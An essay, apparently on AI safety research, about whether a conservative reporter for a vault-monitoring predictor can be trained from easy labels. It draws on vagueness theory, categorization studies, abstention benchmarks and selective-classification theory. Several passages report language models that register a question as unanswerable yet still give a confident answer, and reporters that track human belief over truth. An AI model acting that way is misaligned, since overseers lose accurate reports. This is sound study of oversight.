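Each reading assigns a label to every case. A reporter that answers YES for the reassembled stone is conservative if the matter reading or the form reading is correct, but it breaks its guarantee if the history reading is correct. Someone who has only seen people move diamonds could have learned any of these meanings, because they differ only in the other three cases. Philosophers call such cases borderline, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has them. Philosophers agree much less about what is true in borderline cases.

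### Sharp boundaries that nobody can find

In *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, Timothy Williamson (1996) defends the epistemic view, which holds that what people say with vague words is true or false even in borderline cases, though in those cases they cannot know which. *Can vagueness cut out at any order* describes this as the view that exactly one sharp interpretation of the language is correct. If so, at most one column of the table is right, since the table may not include the correct interpretation.

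Wright (1995) explains what the epistemic view implies for a sorites series, a long series of cases that each barely differ from the one before, in a critical discussion titled *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*. Suppose a machine turns the diamond to dust in a million tiny steps. According to the epistemic view, the diamond still exists after one particular step and is gone after the next, and people hesitate and disagree about the middle of the series because they don't know which step that is.

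This theory supplies the total labelling that the co-author's argument needs, but it also makes the identifier less plausible. T now includes every borderline case whose hidden answer is YES, and the process would have to reach them all. Suppose the last true YES comes at step 400,000. The finished reporter would answer YES at that step, and engineers who knew it was conservative would know the answer was right. Yet Williamson maintains in *What makes it a heap?* (1996) that speakers of the language cannot recognise where the boundary lies, so the engineers would have found it by starting from labels supplied by people who cannot find it themselves.

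These claims are consistent, because the reporter has access to a predictor's computation and speakers do not. But Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, also explains people's ignorance in a way that seems to apply to the engineers too. He argues that knowledge requires a margin for error, so someone knows a thing only if it is also true in all sufficiently similar situations. At step 400,000 there is no margin, since a slight difference in how people used the word would have moved the boundary. Engineers who want to know that every YES is right would therefore have to make the reporter stop short of the boundary, and it would miss some true YES cases. A follower of Williamson can thus accept a true boundary and still deny that another useful predictor is always available, although the reporter could answer many new cases before it came close to the boundary.

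An old objection to the epistemic view is that nothing in how people use a word seems able to single out one step in a million as the boundary. One defence of the view is that a statement is false by default when usage favours neither answer. If the owner asks whether the diamond still exists, a conservative reporter can then correctly answer NO. But if the owner asks whether the plan has destroyed the diamond, and usage is evenly balanced there too, the true answer is also NO, which sounds reassuring.

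### What is true on every reading

Fine's theory, supervaluationism, allows for borderline cases that have no answer. On this theory, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the language completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If the three readings in the table are the admissible ones, "the same diamond is in the vault" is true after the move and neither true nor false after any of the other plans, so T contains only the moved stone.

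Under Williamson's theory, too, a reporter must answer YES only for the moved stone, because it cannot tell which column is correct and has to be safe whichever it is. Under his theory, its NO for the reassembled stone may be wrong, an error the safety guarantee permits, whereas under Fine's the question has no right answer.

A sentence can also be true on every reading when its parts are not. Consider the claim that at least one of two plans, cutting the stone in half or reassembling it, leaves the same diamond in the vault. On the matter reading, both plans do. On the history reading, only cutting it does, and on the form reading, only reassembling it does. The claim is therefore true on all three readings, even though neither plan leaves the same diamond on all three. A reporter may answer YES when asked whether at least one of the plans keeps the diamond, but a planner would be wrong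 to treat that answer as permission to carry out whichever plan it prefers.

Fine calls such logical relations between borderline statements "penumbral connections", and he uses them to argue against treating "indefinite" as a third value alongside true and false. If a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indefinite, because it only repeats the first statement. Both compounds join two indefinite statements with "and", but the results differ, so no truth table for "and" can give the right answer in both cases. A reporter that stored only a label of YES, NO or "ambiguous" for each simple question would face the same difficulty with compound questions, so it would need to keep the readings themselves.

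Much depends on which readings are admissible. Fine's formal account treats admissibility as primitive, guided by what people intuitively take the words to mean. If an engineer leaves out the history reading, "the same diamond is in the vault" becomes true of the reassembled stone, and the reporter may answer YES. If the history reading was a proper way to understand the owner's question, that YES violates the guarantee. Including a reading that doesn't belong is less dangerous, since it can only remove YES answers. A cautious engineer would therefore include too many readings. But one can always add another, such as a reading on which a diamond stops being the same diamond once anybody moves it, and with enough of them no YES outside the easy set would survive.

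Fine later replaced his 1975 supervaluationism with an approach on which vagueness concerns a whole range of cases, not merely a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his 2020 version as a challenge to the possibility of a borderline case. If he is now right, it may be a mistake to say that the concept leaves any one stone, considered alone, undecided. An engineer could still promise that the reporter will answer YES only in clear cases, but would have to describe the remaining cases differently.

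### Situations that nobody foresaw

In 1945, Friedrich Waismann pointed out that some words cause no trouble in ordinary use but could do so in situations that have never come up. One of his examples is a cat that later grows to a gigantic size, or that can be revived after death when normal cats cannot. It is unclear whether to call this animal a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. He called this feature of words open texture. As Margalit explains in *Open Texture*, the argument is that no set of rules can determine how to apply an empirical term in every possible situation, because nobody can imagine them all.

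Fine draws roughly the same distinction. "Bald" has actual borderline cases, but it would have none in a world where every man was either hairless or had a full head of hair. It would still be vague there in a second sense, because borderline cases would remain possible. "Diamond" may be close to this condition today, since a jeweller can work for a lifetime without meeting a stone that is neither clearly a diamond nor clearly not one. But a powerful planner searches through possible plans and can carry out the one it chooses, which may leave a borderline case in the vault that nobody would otherwise have met.

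This makes it hard to keep C free of ambiguous cases. Engineers can list exclusions only for situations somebody has imagined, such as a plan that grinds the diamond to dust. The same problem affects Fine's admissible readings. Before anyone thought of reassembling a stone atom by atom, there was little reason to distinguish its history from its form. A YES that is true on every reading people have stated so far could be false on one they would recognise as soon as the case arose.

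But usage can settle a case that nobody foresaw. If a thief removes the diamond with a machine nobody has imagined, the diamond is gone, even though no rule for using the word "gone" mentions the machine. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to separate semantic points from epistemic ones and for seeming to think that only definitions draw boundaries. People who learn a word from examples can apply it to many things nobody described to them. Open texture is therefore a reason to doubt that usage settles every case, but it doesn't justify a reporter withholding YES from every unfamiliar case.

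### Examples that fit more than one rule

Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, posed a more radical problem. In his example, a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. All his answers fit addition, but they also fit an invented function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. When someone asks him for 68 plus 57, he should say 125 if he has meant addition all along and 5 if he has meant quus. Any further rule he has learned, such as a method for counting, is open to the same doubt, because he has applied it only finitely many times too. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about the person determines which function he meant.

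Human labels for the easy set likewise fit the concept "diamond" and countless others that agree with it on those cases and differ elsewhere. The sceptic claims that nothing the labeller has done or thought fixes a boundary outside the cases he has already dealt with. This goes further than saying that engineers can't tell which concept he has in mind, since a true boundary would then still exist and they would only have to find it. If the sceptic is right, there is no true YES beyond the easy set, no reporter can be both conservative and helpful, and the co-author is right that there are no facts for a guarantee to refer to. But the same argument would leave "68 plus 57" without a right answer, so it gives no special reason for pessimism about machines that answer questions about diamonds.

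David Lewis argued that what words mean depends partly on what the world is like. On his view, some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. When several properties fit people's use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural one, which is why "plus" means addition rather than quus. Lewis's account offers more hope for a conservative YES than the sceptic's does, because labels for easy cases and a ranking of properties by naturalness could together pick out one boundary far beyond the labelled cases.

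A learning method would also need its own ranking that agreed with the natural one. The write-up specifies a simple function of the predictor's trace, but a function can be simple to compute from a network's neurons without corresponding to any real similarity in the world. For instance, the human simulator may be simpler than the direct translator, although the presence of a diamond is surely a more natural property than what a person watching a video would believe.

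Naturalness also gives little reason to prefer any of the three readings of "the same diamond". It can rule out contrived concepts, such as one that means diamond until the end of the century and glass afterwards, but matter, history and form all mark real similarities. Flint and co-authors make a similar point when they write that reality has "many joints" and that people can keep track of only a few.

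People don't always apply words according to the property a scientist would pick, either. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, describes research by Malt which found that people consider where a liquid came from and what it is used for, as well as its chemical make-up, when deciding whether to call it "water". Lewis could reply that fit with how people use a word counts as well as naturalness, so everyday "water" may refer to something less tidy than H₂O. A reporter that went by chemistry would then sometimes answer YES wrongly.

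### How far people agree

Psychologists have measured how consistently people apply ordinary nouns. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit, and asked whether each item belonged to the category. The students judged every pair again in a second session. A separate group of 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

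The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about typical members of a category, such as chairs for furniture, and about unrelated items, such as cucumbers. They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their answers. The share of answers that went against the majority was 2% for some of the most typical items and 47% for some less typical ones. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, reports that people changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time.

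McCloskey and Glucksberg took the results to suggest that natural categories have no clear boundaries. They fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because people who didn't know where a sharp boundary lay would hesitate in the same way. The agreement at the two extremes matters more for an identifier, because it suggests that engineers could find an easy set for many everyday concepts if they kept well away from borderline cases such as bookends. However, even 2% dissent is more than the write-up's definition allows if any of it reflects error.

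People can disagree much more about stranger cases. In an earlier study that Hampton describes, his participants read about the offspring of two zebras that, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third said that it was really a zebra. Similarly, only a third said "orange" for a fruit from an orange tree that looked and tasted like a lemon because of its growing conditions. In both cases, as with the reassembled diamond, the thing's history conflicts with its form. Hampton adds that some participants may have believed that a diet really could change an animal's kind, in which case they were disagreeing partly about biology rather than the word.

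People give weight to how a thing got to its current state, as Christiano and colleagues want a reporter to do. In a study by Rips that Hampton reviews, participants judged a birdlike creature that turned into an insectlike one. When hazardous chemicals had caused the change, they judged the changed creature more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When the change was a normal stage of its life, they judged even the young, birdlike form more likely to be an insect. Hampton cautions that each participant gave all the judgments together and may have felt pressure to vary them.

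Some of the disagreement comes from people using different criteria. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (2013) reanalysed judgments about eight everyday categories to see whether people differed only in how readily they accepted an item as a member. For most of the categories, participants fell into distinct groups that emphasised different aspects. In the diamond example, some people would use the matter reading and others the form reading. If engineers pooled labels from both groups, the labels might agree on every case in the easy set and still express two concepts that cover different cases.

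In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count how many concepts lie behind a single word. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about animals and half about American politicians. Each participant saw 36 pairs from their category and chose which of the two was more similar to a single target, such as a finch. Every pair appeared twice, and participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. A statistical model then grouped people with similar answers, allowing for this inconsistency and using fewer groups where the data permitted.

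With up to 100 people per word, the model found between 5 and 13 groups for the animals and between 9 and 19 for the politicians. By this measure, the chance that two randomly chosen people shared a concept was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the model found similar numbers of groups.

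These numbers are weaker evidence against a true boundary than they seem, because Marti and colleagues measured judgments of similarity and features and did not ask people what the words applied to. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still pick out the same penguins at a zoo. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they differed over whether seals are graceful. Whether a diamond is in a vault is closer to the questions on which most participants agreed.

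The study also casts doubt on how well people judge whether they agree. Participants guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they had. They guessed about two thirds across most of the range of true figures, and even those whose answer almost nobody shared usually believed that they were in the majority. In the forum discussion, a co-author of the write-up had argued that people can learn each other's concepts from very few examples, and can see when somebody else has "got it". The findings of Marti and colleagues suggest that this impression is often unreliable. A labeller may feel sure that a case is easy because he doesn't realise that others understand the word differently. Engineers could catch some of these cases by comparing labels from several people, but only among the cases that people are able to label.

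## Letting the system answer "ambiguous"

Comparing labels can expose some disagreements about a word, but a reporter that can answer only YES or NO must still choose one when usage doesn't determine the answer. The commenter who saw no need for the true function to be total proposed allowing "ambiguous" as a third answer. The reporter would recognise easy cases, solve some of the hard cases that have an answer, and call everything else ambiguous. The commenter admitted that there might be no way to test whether a case really is ambiguous, but thought a planner using such a reporter could still keep the diamond safe.

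Under this proposal, C can include every situation a planner might bring about. T still contains the YES cases, F contains the NO cases, and the concept assigns no label to the rest.

### Two wordings of the safety guarantee

Flint and co-authors word the safety guarantee in two ways. Their introduction requires that the reporter never answer YES when the true answer is NO, while their formal definition requires that the true answer be YES whenever the reporter answers YES. These requirements are equivalent under a total labelling, where every case that isn't truly NO is truly YES. They differ under a partial labelling, where some cases are neither. The introduction's version requires only that the boundary B share no case with F, so it permits a YES for a stone that a plan has ground to dust. The formal definition forbids that YES because it requires B to lie inside T.

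Under the lenient wording, the generalization guarantee also no longer ensures any new correct answers. Suppose again that case 6 in the ten-case example is ambiguous, and that a reporter adds only a YES for it. The reporter has answered YES outside the easy set and has never answered YES where the truth is NO, so it counts as both helpful and conservative, even though it has given no new correct answers.

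Repeating the procedure makes the problem worse, because the YES for case 6 becomes a training label for the next round. If the engineers then ask the opposite question, "Is the diamond absent from the vault?", another reporter may also answer YES for case 6, since that answer isn't false either. The engineers would end up with one collection of reporters saying that the diamond is in the vault in case 6 and another saying that it isn't, without either breaking its guarantee.

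Under the strict wording this can't happen, and the process still ends at cases 1 to 5. The guarantee refers only to the definite YES cases, so it doesn't need a total boundary.

The reporter must still get one boundary right, though, between YES and ambiguous. The easy set used for training contains only cases that people answer YES or NO without error, so none of its examples is labeled "ambiguous". Engineers could add some that are, such as the stone cut in half, but only for the kinds of ambiguity that somebody has already thought of.

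### What remains after both questions

In the example so far, the engineers have always found another useful predictor. Suppose now that they can't find one for case 5, where the diamond is safe, or for case 9, where it is gone. They run the process on the original question and on its opposite, then combine the results.

| Cases | What the concept settles | Reply after both runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | YES | YES |
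| 5 | YES | None |
| 6 | Nothing | None |
| 9 | NO | None |
| 7, 8 and 10 | NO | NO |

Cases 5, 6 and 9 look the same to the engineers. If the reporter replied "ambiguous" to all three, it would be wrong about cases 5 and 9, which are merely unknown. "No answer" would be a more accurate reply.

The difference affects what people should do next. More sensors or a better predictor might settle case 5, but no instrument could settle case 6, where the owner would have to say what he wanted his question to mean. Asking him to rule on case 9 would be dangerous, because he might decide that the stone still counts as being in the vault when a thief has it.

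The engineers could try a third question, "Is it ambiguous whether the diamond is in the vault?", and label some examples. But this would work only if the predictor also computes something useful for answering that question. Tracking where the diamond is helps a network forecast video, but tracking whether English speakers would hesitate over the word "diamond" helps little, unless the network also has to forecast people talking about such cases.

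Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had earlier worked on a problem with a similar name, inductive ambiguity identification. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes it as training a system to detect when its training data leave the classification of a new case badly underdetermined, and to tell its operators. The paper illustrates the problem with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, and its developers found that it was judging brightness, because every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one. A better system would have detected that it had no photographs of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asked its operators about such cases.

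In the terms used here, an American tank in sunshine is unknown to that network, not ambiguous. Any soldier could say what it is, so one label would be enough to resolve the case. A vehicle with an American hull and a Soviet turret would be ambiguous, because the soldier might have no answer, however many photographs he had seen. The LessWrong wiki entry *inductive ambiguity* suggests that a learner in the tank story could ask which of several possible categories its user meant, or generate new pictures that tell them apart. To answer that question about the hybrid vehicle, the user would first have to decide which category it belongs in.

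Taylor and colleagues discuss several ways to detect the unknown cases. An active learner, for example, keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and asks for a label where those hypotheses disagree. If it asks about an American tank in sunshine, the reply eliminates the brightness hypothesis. But the learner detects the gap only if the right hypotheses are on its list. Taylor and colleagues add that most work on active learning assumes either a very simple list of hypotheses or test cases drawn from the same source as the training data. An adversary can break the second assumption by disguising his tanks once he learns the system is in use, and a planner can break it by searching for plans that get the answer YES.

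### A planner can choose its cases

The commenter argues for the third answer on the grounds that a planner, unlike a classifier that must handle any case it is given, helps decide which cases will exist. To make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano, the planner can aim for a future in which the volcano contains nothing that anyone could mistake for a person. This doesn't require a theory that sorts every arrangement of molecules into persons and non-persons. Likewise, if some plan protects the diamond without taking it apart, the vault's owner doesn't need to settle the case of the reassembled diamond.

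For this to work, the reporter must keep the strict guarantee for every plan the planner can propose, and it must answer YES to at least one plan the planner can carry out. Neither condition requires a complete boundary, and a reporter that gave no answer for 99% of all plans could satisfy both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Taylor's co-authors, had asked for this kind of test in 2008. He worried that an AI trying to predict people might build models of them so detailed that the models were themselves people, and that it would kill them whenever it discarded a hypothesis. To prevent this, he wanted a "nonperson predicate", a function that returns 1 for every person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else. A result of 0 means that the model is not a person and the AI may use it, but a result of 1 could mean a person, a non-person or a case in doubt.

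The two wordings of the safety guarantee reappear here. A predicate that never returns 0 for a person could still return 0 for something on the border of being one. But Yudkowsky also wrote that a 0 should mean the thing is definitely not a person, which is the strict wording. He allowed for several such predicates, any one of which could clear a model, just as Flint and co-authors let a collection answer YES if any of its reporters does. He hoped that quick, simple predicates would clear the vast majority of models, leaving more specific ones for models of actual people.

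He had no nontrivial predicate to offer. He thought half an understanding of consciousness would be enough in theory, because one needs to know only when a process is not conscious. But he suspected that in practice nobody can clear up only half of their confusion. This is a reason to be careful with the planner argument, which depends on someone being able to pick out clear cases of a concept without understanding the unclear ones. That seems right for diamonds on shelves but is less obvious for minds, where people may not know which features make the clear cases clear.

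### Where "clearly" runs out

The planner needs a plan that is clearly YES, but "clearly" is also vague, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. In the series that turns the diamond to dust in a million tiny steps, the last step at which the diamond clearly exists will be no easier to name than the last step at which it exists. If there is such a step, then "Does the diamond clearly exist?" has a total labelling with a hidden boundary, which the third answer was supposed to avoid. If there isn't, then T has no exact boundary, and for some reporters there is no fact about whether they have kept their guarantee.

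This problem is worst for the repeated procedure. Suppose people label the first 1,000 steps, and each new reporter labels only 100 steps beyond its training data. Each round seems cautious, but after 9,990 rounds the process labels a heap of dust a diamond. The strict guarantee implies that the process must stop at some round, but an engineer who trusts each round because its extension is small can't tell which one. Measuring each new case's distance from the original human labels, instead of the latest ones, would stop the drift, but the process would then end long before it had found all of T.

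The planner's task is easier because it can avoid borderline cases. Suppose reasonable people could say that the diamond stops clearly existing at step 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000. A reporter that answers YES only up to step 10,000 is safe on all three views, which is roughly what a supervaluationist would recommend. "Reasonable" is vague too, so someone could ask for cases that are clearly clear, and then for cases that are clearly clearly clear. If each further "clearly" removes at least one step, enough of them will eliminate every step in a finite series, including steps at which nobody would hesitate. But an engineer who wants a margin of safety can stop long before that. If the planner can leave the diamond whole, it doesn't matter much whether the margin ends at step 10,000 or step 5,000.

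In this example, the steps lie in a single line and each one makes the stone worse. The margin is harder to measure for real plans, which differ in thousands of respects at once. A plan can resemble familiar ones in nearly all of them and still differ in the one that matters, so a planner needs some idea of which differences count to stay far from the edge. Higher-order vagueness doesn't defeat the planner argument, but the argument needs a measure of distance that neither a partial labelling nor the safety guarantee provides.

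### The cost of refusing

A reporter can easily stay inside T by refusing every unfamiliar plan, but the owner of the vault wanted a reporter because familiar plans fail. If plans that use one actuator could stop a clever thief, the owner wouldn't need a reporter, because people can check those plans themselves. Doing nothing also fails, because the thief comes anyway.

The write-up's definition of helpfulness is too weak here because it guarantees only one YES outside the easy set, and that YES might be for a plan that moves two actuators on a night when nobody is trying to break in. The planner needs a YES for at least one plan that is good enough for the threat it faces. A co-author of the write-up also remarked that developers who simply outlawed very sophisticated plans would lose out commercially to developers with laxer standards.

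Readers of Yudkowsky's post ran into the same problem. One had considered 10 or 20 approaches to a nonperson predicate and found only one of any value, and even that one would probably have restricted an AI's models of other minds too much to be acceptable. According to a description that Butnaru quotes in a forum comment, the predicate can label many harmless programs "don't know", but the difficulty is that it must also pass some very complex ones, such as programs that model humans acceptably well. According to the same comment, the predicate must also not create and harm a person while it evaluates a program.

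Taylor and colleagues include the trade-off in another of their problems, conservative concepts, which is the problem of how to train a classifier whose concepts exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases but remain useful. This differs from noticing that the data are insufficient, because a strange object might fit everything a person has said about a concept and still not be what he wanted. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), based on a talk about the same research agenda, also lists "ambiguous test examples" and "edge cases that still satisfy the goal" as separate problems.

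How much the planner loses by avoiding ambiguous cases also depends on how much of the world a question covers. A planner can keep a volcano empty, but it can't clear every borderline case from a whole planet, which already has embryos, patients in comas and many kinds of animal that make "nobody is suffering" ambiguous. These cases remain even if the planner does nothing, so a strict reporter might never answer YES to such a broad question, and the planner would have no plan to choose. People would have to ask narrower questions, such as whether a named person is alive and well, and accept that the answers leave something out. The planner argument is convincing for the vault and many similar questions, but for questions about everything a powerful system might affect, we can only hope that some available future is clear in every respect that matters.

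### Whether language models abstain

Language models already face a simple version of the problem, since people often ask them questions that have no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested whether 20 models declined to answer when they should. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds: answers that nobody knows, false premises, facts that may have changed since training, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. One question gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without mentioning her weight. Some of the mathematics and science questions are ordinary problems with everything before the final sentence deleted. A response counted as abstaining if it said "I don't know", expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was wrong with the question. Another language model judged the responses,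 and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample.

The results varied widely. Some models abstained on nearly all the questions in a set about things nobody knows, but on almost none of the unanswerable questions in a set of medical cases. Size barely helped, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, although this figure comes from comparing only two reasoning models with the models they were built from. These models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Instructions that described when to abstain improved the results. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

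Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on any particular model. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Training a model to do well on such tests teaches it to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

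Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure loses a whole point. At a threshold of 0.999 the penalty is 999 points, and it grows without limit as t approaches 1. A guarantee that rules out every wrong YES corresponds to that limit, where a model should answer only when it is certain.

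This scheme handles unknown answers better than ambiguous ones. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some errors depend on what the user meant, as when someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their definition of an error excludes these cases. A reporter asked about the reassembled diamond would have the same problem, because p is the chance that an answer is right, and the concept may not determine a right answer.

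In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) study models that notice a problem with a question and answer anyway. They call a question under-specified unless its context supports exactly one answer. The models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions, though the lowest figure belongs to a fairly small open model. They then trained two models with rewards for abstaining correctly, which raised the abstention rate of one, a version of Qwen3, from 21.1% to 63.6%. But its written reasoning identified missing information in 77.8% of the questions, so it sometimes noticed the problem and still invented an answer.

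Gu and colleagues nearly closed this gap by training the model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it decides the question isn't. The model then abstained almost every time it had detected a problem. The method can't help with problems the model never detects, which are the dangerous ones for a reporter. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports gains from a different change to the training rewards.

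Some of the evidence comes from inside the models, where a reporter would look. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but don't report this in their answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) examined whether one internal signal covers several kinds of unanswerable question in six open-weight models. In conversations where the user had left something out, a simple test on the model's internal values identified when to ask for clarification almost as well as a test that was given the true labels. This makes it more plausible that a predictor's trace might reveal when a question has no answer, but information missing from a conversation is much easier to detect than a gap in a concept.

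Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, came closest to testing the difference between ambiguous and unknown. They put over 3,500 questions to 18 models without tools. Each model could answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question lacked a unique answer, or reply "Model Uncertain" if it had one that the model couldn't find. They scored each label out of 100, giving full marks to a model that used it for all the right questions and no others. On questions that required wide knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for "Data Uncertain" but only 29.0 for "Model Uncertain". On reasoning questions, a large Qwen3 model scored 84.8 for "Model Uncertain", while the version trained to think at length scored 0.0, although it solved slightly more problems.

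Ren and colleagues suspect that models trained heavily on solvable problems learn to treat every problem as solvable, and so treat the question as faulty when they don't find a solution. A reporter with this tendency would tell the vault's owner that his question was ambiguous when the diamond was gone and the reporter had failed to detect its absence.

Even this test doesn't isolate ambiguity in a concept. "Data Uncertain" covers both questions with several meanings and questions with a missing number, which is an unknown fact. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) similarly criticizes AbstentionBench for sorting questions only into answerable and unanswerable. AbstentionBench's questions about opinions and unclear intentions are closer to the vault problem. A direct test would give a model the complete atom-by-atom history of the reassembled stone and check whether it declined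 to say that the same diamond was still there.

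## What a finite set of labels can settle with certainty

Training can make a language model more or less likely to abstain, but a reporter that must never wrongly answer YES needs an exact rule for when to abstain. Learning theorists have such a rule, and it also shows which cases a given set of labels can settle and whether engineers could settle more by repeating a procedure.

### Every hypothesis that fits

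Suppose we number each possible plan for the vault from 0 to 100 by the percentage of the diamond it leaves in one piece. The engineers assume that the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" is YES for every plan at or above some whole number t between 0 and 100, and NO for every plan below it, but they don't know t. A person labels plan 70 YES and plan 40 NO. The first label rules out thresholds above 70 and the second rules out thresholds of 40 or less, which leaves 41 to 70.

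A hypothesis is a rule that assigns YES or NO to every case. The engineers' assumption limits them to a class of hypotheses, in this example the 101 possible thresholds. The version space is the set of hypotheses in the class that fit all the labels, and it now has 30 members. They all assign YES to cases 70 to 100 and NO to cases 0 to 40, but they disagree about cases 41 to 69. The two labels have settled 72 cases and left 29 open.

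A reporter that must never be wrong can answer only where every rule in the version space agrees. If it answered YES to case 55, it would be right if the threshold were 50 and wrong if it were 60, and the labels fit both. Where all the rules agree, the reporter can't be wrong as long as the true rule belongs to the class, because the true rule is then in the version space. The write-up allows a wrong NO, so its reporter could also answer NO where the rules disagree, but it could not safely answer YES there.

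*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) proves that no learner that guarantees zero error, whichever hypothesis in the class is true, can answer more cases than this rule allows. The paper also gives a way to apply the rule without listing the hypotheses. The learner adds the new case to its training data as a YES and looks for a hypothesis that fits, then does the same with NO. If both searches succeed, it must decline, as it does for case 55. For case 80, the search with NO fails because a threshold above 80 would contradict the YES at 70, so the learner can answer YES.

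### Learning in lessons

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, had earlier defined a learner of this kind, which produces a program that outputs "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call the learner reliable if the program outputs "Yes" only for positive cases and "No" only for negative ones. This is stricter than the write-up's safety guarantee because it forbids both kinds of error.

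A learner that always replied "I don't know" would be reliable, so Rivest and Sloan also require it to be useful. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must reply "I don't know" to no more than a fraction ε of the cases that come from the same source as its training examples. The user can make δ and ε arbitrarily small, but smaller values require more examples. The write-up's generalization guarantee is weaker in that it requires only one new YES, but stronger in that this YES must lie outside the easy set from which the training examples come.

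Rivest and Sloan wanted to teach complicated concepts by breaking them into simple parts. Their example is a "dependent" in a simplified version of US tax law. One lesson teaches "my child or my parent", another teaches "under 19 or in college", and later lessons combine these. Each part joins two simpler items with "and" or "or", so it has a manageable number of candidate formulas, and the learner keeps every candidate that fits the labels. In later lessons, the learner uses an example only if the remaining candidates for each earlier part all give the same value. That value must be right, because the correct formula is always among the remaining candidates.

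The finished program rarely has to decline to answer. With enough examples, each surviving candidate probably differs from the correct formula on at most a tiny fraction ε′ of cases. There are at most K candidates in each of l lessons, so they can cause disagreement on at most about lKε′ of all cases, and the learner can choose ε′ to keep this below ε. If the candidates disagree on a strange case, such as a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died, the program can output "I don't know" and identify the part of the concept that caused the disagreement. A teacher can then provide more examples of that part.

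Like the write-up's repeated procedure, each of these lessons relies on what the learner has already worked out. But in every lesson the teacher also supplies new labels, for a part of the concept that no earlier lesson covered. The learner uses its earlier conclusions to describe the new examples, not to label them.

### How much a learner can answer

El-Yaniv and Wiener measure a learner's coverage, which is the share of cases it answers. For a finite class of |F| hypotheses and m training examples, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the unanimity rule covers at least

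1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of the cases from the same source. If there are fewer possible cases than hypotheses, the number of cases replaces |F|. With 101 thresholds, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the learner answers at least 92.7% of cases and is never wrong.

Certainty takes more examples than ordinary learning. An ordinary learner picks any hypothesis that fits the examples and answers every case, and its error depends on the logarithm of |F| instead of |F|. With the same 1,000 examples, it would probably be wrong in less than 0.8% of cases. If there were a million hypotheses and at least as many cases, its error would still probably be under 1.7%, but for a learner that must never be wrong, the formula would guarantee no coverage until the learner had nearly 700,000 examples.

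Thresholds do better than the formula because a single label can eliminate many of them. Some classes of hypotheses lack this advantage. For example, if exactly one of a million settings of the vault's controls releases the diamond, labeling a safe setting eliminates only one hypothesis. Until the learner sees the dangerous setting, it must decline to answer about almost every setting it hasn't seen.

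With infinitely many hypotheses, certainty may be impossible even where ordinary learning is easy. In one of El-Yaniv and Wiener's examples, the cases lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and a straight line between the arcs separates YES from NO. A new point on one arc lies just outside the straight segment between its nearest labelled neighbours, so one line that fits the labels puts it on the same side as those neighbours and another puts it on the other side. The learner therefore has zero coverage however many labels it receives, though an ordinary learner's error would shrink towards zero. If the cases instead come from a fixed mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell curves), coverage approaches 100% as the labels accumulate.

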